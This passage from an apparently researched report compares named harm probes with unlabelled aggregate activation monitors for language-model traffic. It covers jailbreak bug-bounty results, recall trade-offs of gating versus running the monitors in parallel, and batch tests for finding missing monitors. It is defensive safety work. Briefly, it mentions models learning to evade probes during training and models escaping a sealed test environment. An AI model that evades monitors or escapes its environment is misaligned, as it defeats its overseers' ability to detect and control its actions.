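Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which gives the system the lowest rate of the four, but one case is too few for a reliable comparison. If its true rate matched that of the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the test questions since the first two tests. These results support the claim that the probe saved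 computation without an obvious loss of protection, but they are weak evidence that it improved protection. They also don't measure recall on live traffic, where nobody knows how many harmful exchanges got through.

A monitor protects only the traffic it runs on. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on those platforms.

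### Named harms and the missing aggregate

The Gemini and Claude probes were both trained to detect a harm named in advance. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that both systems target misuse by users, so neither addresses misconduct by the model itself, which could include learning during training to evade a probe.

Other safeguards also start from a list of harms. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes for three categories of cyber activity: prohibited uses such as developing computer worms, high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, and other dual uses. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's first stage for biological risks is a fast classifier that checks whether the content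 is about biology at all. This classifier is broader than a jailbreak detector, but it still targets a named topic.

The closest thing to an unlabelled aggregate in service appears to be a research prototype. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a tool for detecting when a model answers from memory instead of from the documents supplied to it. It takes one reading per layer and averages the absolute deviations from normal, each in standard deviations:

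score = (|*x*₁ − *μ*₁|/*σ*₁ + … + |*x*ₙ − *μ*ₙ|/*σ*ₙ) / *n*

Here *x*ᵢ is the reading at layer *i*, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its normal average and standard deviation. Besides the total, the tool shows reviewers which layers deviated, and it has a live dashboard. The tool's threshold assumes that normal readings roughly follow a bell curve, and the paper recommends recalibrating it for each subject area before production use.

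Unlabelled monitoring works in other industries. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a system that flagged events engineers considered relevant, including early signs of faults. But experts had to separate the serious deviations from the merely unusual ones, and planned changes to the network kept shifting what counted as normal. The engineers also repeatedly asked for hints about what caused an alarm. An aggregate signal from a language model's activations would probably have the same problems, and users can also try to evade it.

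### An aggregate as the gate

In the simplest combination, an aggregate signal screens all traffic and named readouts check only what it flags. This saves almost no compute if the readouts are linear, because running them on all traffic takes so little. It can save a lot if the second stage needs a full SAE or a language model.

Whether the saving is worth it depends on recall. In the earlier statistical example with 100 independent readings, if the operator sets the sum of squares to forward 10% of harmless traffic, it will forward 95% of the cases that shift every reading by 0.7 standard deviations, but only 26% of the cases that shift one reading by 3. A named readout of that one reading would forward 96% of the single-reading cases at the same false positive rate. If all 100 harmful exchanges in a million shifted only one reading in this way, a cascade that starts with the sum would catch,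 on average, at most 26 of them.

In experiments, unlabelled detectors have had uneven recall. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.94 for the best methods on several models with at least 8 billion parameters. On Gemma, the Mahalanobis distance almost matched the best method, at 0.901 against 0.904. But the method with the highest recall at a 5% false positive rate differed between models, and an operator can't identify it without labelled cases. One method stayed within a few points of the best on all the larger models, so it might serve as a default. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every method had an AUROC below 0.80 and low recall.

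Using a summed signal to decide which exchanges reach the named readouts also loses the signal's main advantage, which is that it can flag unfamiliar harms. Suppose it flags one and the system passes the exchange to readouts for cyber attacks, deception and self-harm. None of them covers the harm, so they all stay low and the system clears the exchange. To catch such harms, the second stage has to be a reviewer or a language model that can judge cases outside a fixed list.

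An operator should therefore not use an aggregate as the gate for a harm if the harm already has a good named readout, if it is likely to affect only a few directions, or if nobody has measured the aggregate's recall on planted cases of it. An aggregate is a reasonable gate if its recall on planted cases is high and the second stage is both resource-intensive and broad.

### Both in parallel

An operator can instead run both monitors on everything and investigate an alarm from either. The aggregate then adds to the cases that the named readouts find and can't remove any of them.

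Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges are of kinds that have named readouts. The readouts catch 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20. The aggregate catches 30% of each group, independently of the readouts.

| Arrangement | Named kinds found | Unnamed kinds found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named readouts alone | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Aggregate as gate, then readouts | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Both in parallel | 74 | 6 | 80 |

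Running the aggregate in parallel with the named readouts catches about eight more cases, whereas using it as a gate loses 50. But at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the aggregate also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges among the million, so reviewers would read more than 600 of them for each extra case. An operator could have a language model read these alarms first or give reviewers only the highest scores. An aggregate alarm is also a poor basis for blocking a reply, because it leaves the operator with no reason to give the user.

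Training on labelled attacks can improve detection even when the readings stay the same. In supplementary results on Llama 3 8B, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* compares its unlabelled monitor with classifiers trained on the same layer-to-layer measurements that the monitor combines. Each training run used labelled attacks of every type but one, and the classifier was then tested on the omitted type. On average, 9.4% of attacks succeeded against the unlabelled monitor and 5.6% against the best classifier.

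So labelled examples helped even with a type of attack they didn't include. But the held-out attacks relied on triggers, as the others did, and the unlabelled monitor needed no examples of attacks. The 9.4% is the relevant figure for an operator who suspects tampering but has no examples of the trigger. If the two monitors run in parallel, a labelled classifier can cover the known family of attacks while the aggregate covers the rest.

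### An aggregate on batches, to find missing names

The aggregate can also run on stored traffic, where its job is to show which named readouts are missing. The operator compares each week's activations with the reference sample and looks for a difference too large to be chance. The test in *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, described earlier, is suited to this because it also returns the features behind the difference. The work then continues in these steps:

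1. Rank the week's exchanges by how strongly they show those features, and read the highest alongside a random sample.
2. Decide what they have in common. Often this will be something harmless, such as a new product or a school term, and the operator only needs to update the reference sample.
3. If the pattern is harmful, describe it in words and collect labelled examples, including hard negatives on the same subject.
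4. Train a probe on these examples, validate it as for any named readout, and add it to the live monitor.

Step 3 is likely to be the slowest, because a batch might yield only twenty real cases, while the Gemini probes used 1,928 short attack prompts. The operator could fill the gap the way Anthropic produces training data, by writing plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed and having a language model generate examples from them. A few real cases could be enough to write such a rule, but the operator should set some aside to test whether a probe trained on generated text recognises real cases.

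With this arrangement, the first cases will get through, because the alarm comes after the replies have gone out. But one week's reading can lead to a permanent named readout with its own threshold and a measured recall. Operators can also run the new probe on stored traffic to find earlier cases.

Developers already add named monitors in response to events. In 2026, Anthropic started an investigation after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the classifier the company then built to detect attempts to probe or escape such an environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A batch test could sometimes show earlier that a new monitor is needed, if the new behaviour changes the activations enough to stand out from a week of ordinary use.
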